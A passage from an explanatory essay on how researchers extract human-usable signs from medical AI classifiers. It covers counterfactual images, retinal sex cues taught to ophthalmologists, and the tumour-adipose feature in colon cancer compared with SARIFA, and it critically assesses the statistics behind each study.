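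Neither hypothesis seems to have been tested directly yet. Testing the eyelid hypothesis would mean measuring the colour of the eyelid margin in people with diabetes and comparing it with their HbA1c. Testing the choroid hypothesis would mean comparing men and women of the same age with similar eyes and pigmentation. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a Japanese study published in 2026, still describes the features behind AI's prediction of sex as elusive.

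### Changes nobody could describe

The paper gives only a few sentences to what may be its most telling result. For some attributes, the experts could see the image changing but were "unable to clearly describe or rationalize the change". Lang and colleagues don't say how many attributes this applied to. None of them is among the 15 in the panel's tables, which all have a description.

An expert could drop implausible or unclear changes before the panel met, and we should expect hidden features to be among them. A sign that a doctor can name at once is usually one that doctors already knew about, whereas a truly unfamiliar one may have no name and might seem implausible. The classifier for sex had the strongest signal of all the tasks on eye photographs, but the panel discussed only one of its six attributes. Some of the other five may have been repeats, so we can't tell how much was lost.

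Failing to describe a change is more serious than failing to explain it. Doctors can use a sign without knowing its cause, as long as they can recognise it and tell colleagues what to look for. If nobody can describe the change, researchers don't know what to measure. Doctors might still be able to learn the difference from examples, but a discussion panel doesn't test that.

The animations had made the change visible in these cases, so faintness wasn't the problem. The experts may have been looking at a real feature that has no name, several changes at once, or a mistake by the generator.

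### Whether experts notice the generator's mistakes

Ilanchezian and colleagues' reader study gives some idea of when experts notice such mistakes. Participants had up to 20 seconds per question to pick the generated image out of three. With fundus photographs, they did little better than guessing when the generated image came from the diffusion model, though they easily spotted images from an older method. Among the diffusion model's images, they spotted healthy retinas more easily than diseased ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues think this is because the model smooths the image when it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them.

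The ophthalmologists did much better on the diffusion model's cross-sectional scans of the retina. They did better than chance in all four categories, and picked out the generated image 67% of the time when it was supposed to show a healthy eye. The AI researchers did significantly worse. One likely giveaway was that the model failed to restore a badly diseased retina to its normal thickness. Participants also said that some generated scans looked too regular.

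So specialists seem to notice mistakes in anatomy that they know well, but that knowledge wouldn't help them judge a generated sign of sex.

The study's grading test was also too small to show that generated images are as informative as real ones. The ophthalmologists scored similarly on both, but they made only 200 judgements in total. If their true score on real images is the 81% they got in the test, their true score on generated images could be as low as about 64%.

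### Dermatologists working blind

Another risk is that experts interpret the image to fit the classifier's answer. Lang and colleagues' panel knew what each classifier was predicting and could usually see which way the prediction was moving. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a stricter procedure in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They studied five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two came from smartphone apps.

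A generator produced two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists examined the pairs separately, without knowing which version was which or which classifier the pair came from. They said which version looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the researchers grouped similar descriptions into a standard list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. In all, they reviewed pairs made from 192 photographs for each classifier.

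The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the lesion in most pairs, making it the most common difference. Dermatologists also treat darker pigmentation as a warning sign. But some classifiers responded to features of the surrounding skin that have no established role in diagnosis, such as its texture, hair and pinkness.

It is easy to come up with an explanation for why a classifier responds to a feature such as hair. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes pushed a classifier towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs. In images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, however, hair usually pushed the classifiers towards "benign".

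DeGrave and colleagues tested one of the named features directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 real skin images and recording how each classifier's predictions changed. Making the images pinker made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict "benign" and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict "malignant". Both results matched what the dermatologists had found in the generated images. This is better evidence than a panel's agreement because the researchers changed only the colour. They couldn't do the same for most of the other features, since there was no reliable way to change, say, a lesion's pigment pattern without changing something else.

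The blinding had limits too. The dermatologists could choose their own words, but they could report only differences they noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues accept that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to AI.

### What a panel can establish

A panel can produce a hypothesis or a reason to suspect a confounder, and it can suggest what data would help to decide between them. It can also advise on the tests that follow, but its discussion can't replace them. For the pale eyelid, researchers would first need to change only the colour of the margin in real photographs, to check that the classifier responds to the colour and not to something else that changed in the animation. They would then have to measure whether patients with high blood sugar have paler margins. If so, they would need to rule out age, make-up and other causes, and even then it might not be clear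 that blood sugar was responsible.

Lang and colleagues largely agree. In their summary of the study, under the heading "Hypothesis generation, not causality", they say that the method presents attributes for people to interpret and investigate further, and that researchers may need to build measurements by hand to check a hypothesis.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the panel claimed to have found causes, but a weaker one to the worry that experts name what they already know, because that tendency affects which hypotheses they list. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, published in 2026, warns that confirmation bias can lead people to overestimate a model when they read its heat maps. A counterfactual image is more specific than a heat map, but an expert still has to decide which visible changes matter.

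One way to measure this bias would be to mix in animations of control attributes that have no effect on the classifier, without telling the panel which they are. If the experts found equally convincing medical explanations for those, their explanations of the real attributes would be much weaker evidence. Lang and colleagues don't report a control of this kind. The corneal arcus attribute came closest, because the doctors had to predict the direction of its effect before learning it, and they were wrong.

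## Testing and teaching the retinal signs of sex

A group led by Ipek Oruc, a vision scientist at the University of British Columbia, measured possible retinal signs of sex in real photographs rather than relying on experts' opinions, and then tried to teach the signs to ophthalmologists. As Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), they trained a classifier, studied pictures of what it responded to and turned their impressions into measurements. They then checked those measurements on two new sets of photographs and gave a 15-minute lesson to 57 people.

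### From pictures to 14 predictions

The researchers trained their network on 3,306 fundus photographs, some from a public collection and some from Vancouver General Hospital. They used only healthy eyes, because the network could otherwise learn to recognise diseases that are more common in one sex. They also flipped every photograph of a right eye so that the optic disc was always on the same side. On new photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.66 for the public collection and 0.73 for the hospital. The same kind of network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

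These scores are modest, and the group had a better network. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, an earlier version of the study, describes a more complex network with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79. The researchers made their pictures from the simpler network because the results were easier to understand, so anything extra that the better network had learned remained unexplained.

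The researchers made two kinds of picture. Saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. Feature visualisation altered the photograph itself, changing the pixels a little at a time to raise the network's output for "male" or "female" and blurring the image every ten steps to suppress meaningless speckle. The disc stood out more sharply in the "male" versions, which also gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and it faded in the "female" versions. Unlike StylEx, this method has no generator to keep the result looking like a real retina. The researchers also tried various settings and kept the ones that gave the most interpretable pictures. This is sensible when looking for ideas, but it means the pictures partly reflect what people find easy to read.

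Delavari and colleagues turned their impressions into 14 predictions. They expected men to have a larger, brighter and sharper-edged disc with a darker ring around it. They expected men's vessels to cover more of the whole photograph, of each of its four quarters and of the macula, and to leave a smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea. They also expected men's vessel networks to have more junctions, more branches and a greater total length.

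Delavari and colleagues accept that other people looking at the same pictures might have made a different list. They note that they did not pick out the macula as a theme, although other studies had linked it to sex. They argue that all science starts with subjective observations, and that testing comes afterwards.

### Nine cues, then five

Each prediction needed an exact definition. For the ring around the disc, a program shifted the photograph's overall brightness to a standard level, then averaged the brightness from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times the disc's radius. A second network traced the vessels, and a program reduced the tracing to a diagram of thin lines and counted the junctions and branches.

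The researchers first tested the 14 predictions on 100 hospital photographs that they had not used for training, half from men and half from women, and nine passed. Five of those nine also passed a second test on 400 more photographs. The table gives the effect size, d, the difference between the averages for men and women divided by the spread within each sex.

| Measurement | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Held up? |
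|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Vessel junctions (nodes) | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the macula's side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of the vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the macula's side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
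| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every effect was smaller in the second set than in the first. Men averaged 371 junctions and women 327 in the first set, compared with 349 and 333 in the second, where individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by more than 50.

Some shrinkage in the effects was inevitable. With only 50 photographs of each sex, a cue needed a d of about 0.33 to pass the first test, so a weaker cue could pass only if chance exaggerated it. The researchers deliberately kept the first set small to pick out only the largest effects. But the effects for vessel counts shrank more than chance would usually explain. The two sets of photographs may also have differed in some way, such as sharpness, which affects how many fine vessels the software can trace.

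The second test is much better evidence than the first, but it is weak evidence for two of the five cues, vessel length and coverage of the upper quarter. The published p-values fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is reasonable for predictions fixed in advance, but with the more usual two-sided tests, only the junctions, the branches and the ring would have passed. The analysis also treated the 400 photographs as if each came from a different person, although they came from only 297 patients.

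The published results also contain a small inconsistency. Ten measurements passed the usual threshold in the first set, including vessel coverage of both the macula and the whole photograph. Delavari and colleagues list macular coverage among their nine successes, but their second test includes coverage of the whole photograph instead.

The ring is the most consistent cue, but it is very faint. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average brightness was 0.669 in men and 0.682 in women. The difference is about three shades out of 256, while people of the same sex typically vary by about 14. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers also checked whether harmless irregularities around the disc, such as a crescent of pigment, explained the difference. When they excluded those eyes, the effect size (d) fell only from 0.24 to 0.20, although the smaller sample left the result just short of statistical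 significance.

The vessel results don't quite match the pictures that prompted them. The "male" pictures had gained thick vessels, but in the 400 photographs men's vessels had more branches without covering more of the retina overall than women's. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, published in 2026, found no sex difference in vessel density around the fovea. It cites one study that found a higher density in men and another that found a higher density in women over 60. All three studies looked at small vessels near the centre of the retina, so they don't rule out a difference in the larger branches.

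### A 15-minute lesson

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with fundus photographs. In a two-alternative forced choice task, each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. Participants had no time limit and were not told whether they were right.

The participants then saw a short presentation that described and illustrated the cues, such as the brighter ring in women and the more prominent vessels in men. Next, they practised on 50 pairs, and the correct photograph was highlighted after each answer. The presentation and practice took about 15 minutes. They then judged 100 pairs again without feedback.

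| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Afterwards, both got about two-thirds of the pairs right. Delavari and colleagues report an effect size of 2.64 for the ophthalmologists' improvement, much larger than the cues' 0.2 or 0.3, because it compares the 14-point gain with the small spread of scores between participants. It shows that the improvement was consistent, but the ophthalmologists still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

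Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, where novices matched professionals after reading Biederman and Shiffrar's one-page instruction sheet. They suggest that in both cases the rule is hard to find, but almost anyone can apply it once they know it.

The comparison holds for the role of experience, but the cues in chicks are stronger. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices were 84% correct when judging one picture at a time, which would correspond to roughly 92% on pairs. The shape of a single small swelling is often enough to tell a chick's sex, whereas men and women overlap heavily on every retinal cue that the Vancouver group measured.

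### What 66% means

Accuracy in this kind of test can be compared directly with a classifier's AUC. If a viewer always picks the photograph that looks more male, the share of correct answers is the chance that a random man's photograph looks more male to that viewer than a random woman's. AUC is defined as the same probability, with the classifier's score in place of the viewer's impression.

This holds for an unbiased observer, but someone who tends to choose the left-hand picture when unsure will score slightly below their AUC. Seeing two photographs side by side may raise scores, because comparing two shades is easier than judging each one alone.

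On this scale, the ophthalmologists finished with an AUC of about 0.66. The network had the same AUC on the public photographs and a somewhat higher one, 0.73, on the hospital's. Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97, which means it would pick the man in 97 pairs out of 100. An ophthalmologist who gets 66% of pairs right would be right about 61% of the time when judging a single photograph.

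Delavari and colleagues say the similar scores are consistent with people having taken in everything that the researchers learned from the network. We can check this by working out how far the measured cues could take a viewer. If a cue follows a bell curve in each sex, a viewer who relies on it alone will be right in this share of pairs:

share correct = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number of junctions (d = 0.30) gives 58%, the ring (d = 0.24) gives 57%, and vessel coverage of the upper quarter (d = 0.19) gives 55%.

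Cues that vary independently of one another combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined d = √(0.30² + 0.24² + 0.19²) = 0.43

share correct = Φ(0.43 / √2) = Φ(0.30) = 62%

Real viewers should do worse. The calculation assumes that they measure each cue as precisely as the software does and give it the right weight, but nobody can count 350 junctions at a glance. Retinas with more junctions probably also have more area covered by vessels, so those two cues overlap. The calculation leaves out branches and total length because they are nearly the same measurement as junctions. Even including them, and treating all five cues as independent, the limit would be only 65%.

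Both groups scored slightly above that limit after 15 minutes of teaching, so they probably had help from something other than the measured cues.

### Where the extra accuracy could have come from

The choice of photographs is one possible explanation for the difference. Delavari and colleagues don't explain in the article where the test photographs came from or how they paired them. If they picked pairs in which the cues were easy to see, people would score higher than they would on random patients. Even a random choice could have produced the difference. A viewer who would get 62% right in the long run will often get 66% on a given set of 100 pairs, because the score typically varies by about five points between sets. Testing 57 people doesn't average out this variation if they all saw the same pairs.

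The participants may also have learned from the feedback on the 50 practice pairs, including things that the presentation never mentioned and that they might not be able to put into words. A control group that practised with feedback but did not see the presentation would have tested this. If that group had also reached 66%, the cues would have added nothing. A second control group could have taken the test twice with no lesson. Biederman and Shiffrar had a group like that, and its score fell. The Vancouver study had neither group, so it shows that the lesson as a whole worked but not which part was responsible.

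A third possibility is that people see the cues better than the software measures them. "Prominent" vessels could be thicker or have more contrast, neither of which the researchers measured directly. If so, the calculation above underestimates how informative the cues are.

An earlier teaching attempt suggests feedback alone is not enough. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) describes an online quiz that about 210 people completed, including 30 ophthalmologists. A tutorial explained how to judge sex from visible features such as the angle between two veins leaving the optic disc. Participants practised on 50 photographs with feedback, then judged 50 more without it.

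Their average score was 54%, slightly better than guessing. The best players got around 70%, and the ophthalmologists again had no advantage. Because the players judged one photograph at a time, 54% would correspond to about 56% on pairs, 10 points below the Vancouver result. The two lessons had a similar structure and the same amount of practice, so the better result in Vancouver probably came from better cues or easier photographs. We can't tell which from the quiz, and its online volunteers may also have made less effort than participants in a laboratory study.

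In Vancouver, the ophthalmologists got 74% right during practice and the novices 80%, but both groups dropped to 66% in the test that followed. Feedback during practice can't easily explain the drop. It came after each answer, so it could only help with later pairs, and whatever participants learned from it should still have helped them in the test. Tiredness might account for part of the drop, since the participants judged 250 pairs in all.

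A simpler explanation is that the practice pairs were easier. A score of 80% would require a combined d of about 1.2, almost three times what the three cues in the calculation provide. Choosing clear examples is a good way to teach, but we could then infer little about ordinary patients from the practice scores.

Delavari and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on a separate test of how well participants remembered unfamiliar objects. This memory test may measure how well people learn while they are getting feedback, they think, and the advantage may disappear when the feedback stops. Novices who did well on the memory test also tended to do better during practice (a correlation of 0.39), but they did not improve more on the final test. Among the ophthalmologists, the correlation during practice was 0.60, though it fell to 0.20 without one unusual participant.

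The Vancouver team didn't retest its participants, so we don't know whether they retained the rules for even a day. In Raat and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the people who had improved lost most of their gain within about a week. A rule that people can put into words may be easier to remember than an impression.

Oruc thinks the gap between 66% and 100% means that more differences remain undiscovered, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, where Oruc is a member. Poplin and colleagues' score supports this by showing that the photographs contain much more information about sex. But finding more cues of the same kind may not help people much. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take more than 100 independent cues with a d of 0.25 each, and no viewer could keep track of that many. Teaching people to match the best network would take a few much stronger cues, which may not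 exist.

### Measurements that ophthalmologists already had

Ophthalmologists in Japan had already tried a more direct approach than the Vancouver group, which took its predictions from a network. They measured features that their field knew about and tested whether these could predict sex. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck and colleagues' article is a reply with the same title), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) examined 112 healthy young volunteers, measuring the shape of the disc, the angles and curves of the vessels, and the colour at eight places around the disc.

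A formula combining several of these measurements had an AUC of 0.78. To calculate this, Yamashita and colleagues left out one volunteer at a time, fitted the formula to the other 111 and used it to score the one left out. They wrongly describe the result as an accuracy rate of 77.9%, and Delavari and colleagues repeat the error.

The formula relies mainly on colour. One of its ingredients is the red share of the light at a given spot:

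red share = red / (red + green + blue)

Beside the disc, on the side nearest the macula, the average red, green and blue values were 139.5, 91.4 and 40.3 for men and 149.2, 105.6 and 51.9 for women. The red share is therefore 0.51 for the average man and 0.49 for the average woman. If we put each sex's average measurements into the formula, colour accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between the two totals, and the vessels and the shape of the disc account for the rest.

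Delavari and colleagues criticise the Japanese study for testing about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, which makes false positives likely. The criticism applies to the vessel angles and disc shape, whose p-values were between 0.01 and 0.04. The strongest colour differences had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant even after a strict correction.

Yamashita and colleagues found that the area around the disc was darker in men, especially in green and blue light, and the Vancouver group also found a darker ring in men. The two studies used different patients, cameras and methods, and the Vancouver researchers got the idea from a network, so their agreement makes the darker ring the best-supported sign of sex in the retina so far. The difference was about three times as large in the Japanese study, possibly because its volunteers were young and mostly short-sighted.

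The colour may partly reflect the length of the eye. In the Japanese study, men's eyes were on average almost a millimetre longer than women's. A later study of people aged 40 and over on the Japanese island of Kumejima, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, used similar measurements to rate how masculine each retina looked. Within each sex, people with more masculine retinas tended to have longer eyes. A doctor who learned to recognise a "male" retina might therefore be recognising a long eye, and would often mistake long-eyed women for men. Comparing men and women with eyes of the same length would show how much of the colour difference remains.

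Measuring one photograph by hand takes an expert about 10 minutes, according to Yamashita and colleagues. But hand measurement gave them an AUC of 0.78, higher than the 0.73 of the network that Delavari and colleagues explained. The comparison is loose because the patients were different, but it suggests that ophthalmologists already had the means to detect some of the signs of sex. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a later paper by the Kumejima researchers, uses 1,653 healthy eyes to investigate whether their masculinity score is linked to smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes.

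### Real differences and the ones a network uses

A cue can differ between men and women without the network using it. In the earlier version of their study, the Vancouver researchers claimed that the differences they had confirmed were the ones the network used, because the predictions came only from the network. This doesn't follow, because a misleading picture can still prompt someone to measure a feature that happens to differ between the sexes. Conversely, the disc stood out in both the saliency maps and the redrawn photographs, but its size, brightness and sharpness each failed one of the two tests.

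The patients whose photographs the researchers measured were also younger than those the network had learned from, with an average age of 43, compared with 57 and 82 in the two training sets. The researchers report no AUC for the network on the photographs they measured.

Retinal colour differs between the sexes, but Dieck and colleagues' network may hardly have used that difference. Before training it, they adjusted the photographs, which evened out most of the colour differences. The network still got 82.9% right, so it must have relied largely on something other than the colours that dominated Yamashita and colleagues' formula. Dieck and colleagues also covered parts of photographs to see where the network was sensitive, which drew their attention to the area around the disc. They then noticed that the angles between vessels differed between the sexes, as Yamashita and colleagues had also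 found.

Dieck and colleagues also tested one idea about what their network was using to identify sex. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random. This might leave a patchy pattern in the retina that men don't have. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so should lack the pattern. If the network depended on the pattern, it should often have misclassified these women as men. It classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome as female, so they rejected the idea.

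The Vancouver cues need a similar test. Researchers could darken the ring in real photographs and see whether the network's answer moves towards "male", much as DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of changing the colour of skin images. They could also check whether men with darker rings get higher "male" scores than other men. Delavari and colleagues have published their network's outputs and their measurements, which may help others begin this work.

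### Looking for signs of disease

Sex was a convenient test case for Oruc's group because nearly every medical dataset records it. In the group's next published study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell men from women using 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease. A network first trained on healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.75, and one without that earlier training had an AUC of 0.72.

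The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. In the group's earlier work on healthy eyes, the maps looked similar for both sexes. The researchers therefore suggest that the disease may differ between the sexes, with women more at risk of macular swelling and men more at risk of the advanced stage in which new vessels grow.

The pattern may have a simpler explanation that has little to do with diabetes. Ilanchezian and colleagues' BagNet showed the same split between the macula and the disc, and its photographs came mainly from general-population volunteers. Because the researchers matched men and women for severity, they also can't tell from their data whether one sex reaches the advanced stage more often. To find out, they would need to follow patients over time or count cases in an unmatched group.

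The 2025 study produced saliency maps but lacked the measurements and the lesson that made the 2023 study informative. Delavari and colleagues present their idea only as a hypothesis. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026) has a more hopeful title than these results justify. According to the University of British Columbia, Oruc's team is conducting a follow-up study to test the hypothesis.

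## Other attempts to teach people what a model has found

The Vancouver group's lesson used signs that only weakly separate men's retinas from women's. Other researchers have tried to teach people what a model had found in slides of colon cancer, pictures of black holes and butterflies, and chess positions. The cancer researchers could check the result against how long patients lived.

### A warning sign in colon cancer

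Pathologists judge a tumour by examining thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from such slices which patients would die of colorectal cancer. The patients had stage II or III disease, and it is hard to tell, particularly at stage II, who would benefit from chemotherapy after surgery. The network learned from recorded causes of death, so no pathologist told it what to look for. On two sets of new patients, it predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69.

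The network was evidently using more than the facts in a standard pathology report. Age, sex, the tumour's grade, how far it had spread and similar details together explained only 18% of the variation in its risk scores. To find out what else it might be responding to, the researchers sorted pieces of the slides by appearance:

1. They cut the tumour areas into square patches about half a millimetre across.
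2. A second network turned each patch into an embedding, so that patches that look alike got similar lists of numbers.
3. A program sorted 100,000 patches into 200 clusters. It starts with 200 centre points, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
4. For each patient, the researchers calculated the percentage of tumour patches in each cluster. They then fitted a formula that predicts the risk score from those percentages.

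The second network had learned from everyday photographs which images look alike. It had no training on cancer and no connection to the network that produced the risk scores, so the clusters don't come from inside that network. The researchers had to test whether the clusters were related to the scores.

They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the formula accounts for:

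R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

Suppose four patients have risk scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the formula predicts 2, 2, −2 and −2. The average score is 0, so the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. R² is 1 − 4/20, or 80%.

In the real data, the 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in the other. These figures include a correction for the number of clusters, since 200 measurements would explain some of the variation by chance. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%.

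A high R² shows that the clusters correlate with the risk scores, but the network could be responding to something else that tends to occur in the same tumours. Wulczyn and colleagues also had more direct evidence, because the risk network can score a single patch. The highest-scoring cluster averaged 2.76, and the next highest averaged 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer inside small vessels, a known danger sign, averaged 1.03.

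Pathologists described typical patches from the ten clusters without knowing which ones were linked to high risk. In the highest-scoring cluster, they saw small clumps of moderately to highly abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers called this the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. The percentage of a patient's tumour patches that showed TAF predicted death from the cancer with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, nearly as well as the whole network.

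The descriptions also revealed a possible confounder. One of the ten clusters consisted of out-of-focus patches and was associated with lower risk. A slide scanner's focus has nothing to do with a patient's cancer, although these patches also tended to show less aggressive tumour. In the second set of patients, the association with lower risk could have been due to chance.

### Learning to recognise it

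The researchers then tested whether people could recognise TAF. Two pathologists and three people from other fields, all co-authors of the study, looked at 50 examples and practised on another 50 patches with feedback. They then sorted 200 new patches, half of which came from the TAF cluster. The pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the others got 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

An answer counted as right if it matched the clustering program's. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the program. They had probably formed a shared idea of the feature that differed slightly from the cluster. Nobody took the test before the training, so we can't tell how much the training helped. The non-pathologists' high scores suggest that TAF is easy to see after a short introduction.

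Sorting patches that a program has already cut out is much easier than examining a whole tumour. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the harder task. Two pathologists at a hospital in Monza, Italy, with eight and 12 years of experience with this type of disease, studied the example patches, looked at TAF at several magnifications and practised on some of the hospital's old cases. They then used an ordinary microscope to examine every tumour slide from 258 patients, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each pathologist rated TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

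The two pathologists gave the same rating in 72% of cases. When the question was only whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. But most patients did not have widespread TAF, so two people rating at random could also agree quite often. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa was 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 68%, since (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. This is higher than the kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 that L'Imperio and colleagues cite for a sign pathologists already use, cancer in small vessels on ordinary slides.

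After settling their disagreements, the pathologists rated TAF as widespread in 63 patients. Of these, 34 (54%) died within four years, compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). Some of this difference could reflect how advanced the cancers were, so the researchers adjusted for stage and calculated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which patients die. Each row of this table gives the comparison group in brackets.

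| TAF rating | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread (less than that) | 1.55 (P = 0.02) | 1.86 (P = 0.07) |
| Widespread (none) | 1.87 (P = 0.004) | 2.29 (P = 0.03) |

The first row was the researchers' planned main analysis, and its result for death from the cancer was not statistically significant. Only 36 deaths counted as deaths from the cancer, so the study had little power to detect an effect. The risk did not rise steadily with the quantity of TAF, although L'Imperio and colleagues describe the link with survival as depending on quantity. Patients with TAF in one place or several places died at about the same rate as patients with none (hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.00), and all of the extra risk was in the group with widespread TAF.

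Widespread TAF still predicted death from any cause after further adjustment for age, sex, grade, cancer in small vessels and other details (hazard ratio 1.79). This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because pathologists, who can see the whole tumour, are readier to call TAF "widespread" when the tumour looks aggressive in other ways. If it did, adjusting for the usual signs of an aggressive tumour should have removed most of the effect.

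The study covered one hospital and only two readers, and Google, where several of the researchers worked, paid for part of it. It is still a stronger test than most in this field, because people learned a feature from a model's output and applied it without the model's help to patients from another country, and their ratings predicted who would die sooner.

### How new the feature was

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described a very similar sign without using AI. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of about five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

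Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two signs by checking Wulczyn and colleagues' published patches for SARIFA:

| Patches | Number showing SARIFA |
|---|---|
| The 25 most typical TAF patches | 25 |
| The other 150 TAF patches | 92 |
| 125 patches without TAF | 0 |

SARIFA appeared in 67% of the TAF patches. In most of the rest, other tissue separated the tumour from nearby fat. A few did not show tumour next to fat at all, and in these the clustering program had apparently misclassified inflammation or nerve tissue as tumour cells.

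Direct contact may be what matters for survival. Of 138 patients with SARIFA-negative tumours in a public dataset, 45 had TAF, and their survival was not significantly worse than that of the other 93 (P = 0.22 for death from any cause). But the survival curves differed in the expected direction, and the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect because the groups were small and most patients had only one slide available.

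If direct contact is what matters, the pathologists' definition is better than the one that came from the model. It is also easier to apply, since "touching" needs no distance cutoff. Reitsam and colleagues suggest using SARIFA to refine TAF.

TAF was new to standard practice. The first reports on TAF and on SARIFA in colon cancer both appeared in 2021, so the model had not just rediscovered a textbook feature. But pathologists could see the feature and did find it by themselves. They had always been able to recognise tumour cells and fat cells but had lacked a reason to pay attention to the two together. TAF therefore belongs with the features that clinicians miss because nobody has looked for them, and we can learn little from it about features that are too faint or too spread out to see.

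The agreement between the two signs makes both more credible. Reitsam and colleagues also found that two genes involved in handling fat were more active in tumours with TAF than in those without it, as they had previously found for SARIFA. This gives biologists a starting point, but it doesn't show that contact with fat makes a tumour more dangerous. The comparison isn't fully independent, because several people behind the TAF studies, including Wulczyn and L'Imperio, co-wrote it. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue sign discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice.

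### From clusters to sparse autoencoders

Wulczyn and colleagues' program put each patch in exactly one cluster. A patch that contains fat, inflammation and scar tissue goes into the cluster that best matches its overall appearance, so a single cluster can mix several features. More recent work on pathology images uses sparse autoencoders, which can describe a patch as a combination of features.

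*SCALE* (2026) is one example. It starts with embeddings of 1,536 numbers from UNI2-h, a network for pathology images. A sparse autoencoder converts each embedding x into a longer list z of 12,288 numbers, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and b to reduce a loss with two parts:

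loss = squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of the numbers in z

The second part penalises the autoencoder for every number above zero, so it learns to describe each patch with only a few non-zero numbers. A patch with tumour next to inflamed fat might have a value of 0.9 for one unit, 0.4 for another and zero for nearly all the rest. If the first unit is active whenever fat is present and the second whenever there is inflammation, a pathologist could name each one by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly. *SCALE* treats every unit as a candidate concept.

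*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) applies named features of this kind to Gleason grading, the standard system for prostate cancer. Pathologists already know the Gleason patterns well, so this is a sensible place to check whether the names fit, but a less demanding test of whether the method can reveal something pathologists don't know.

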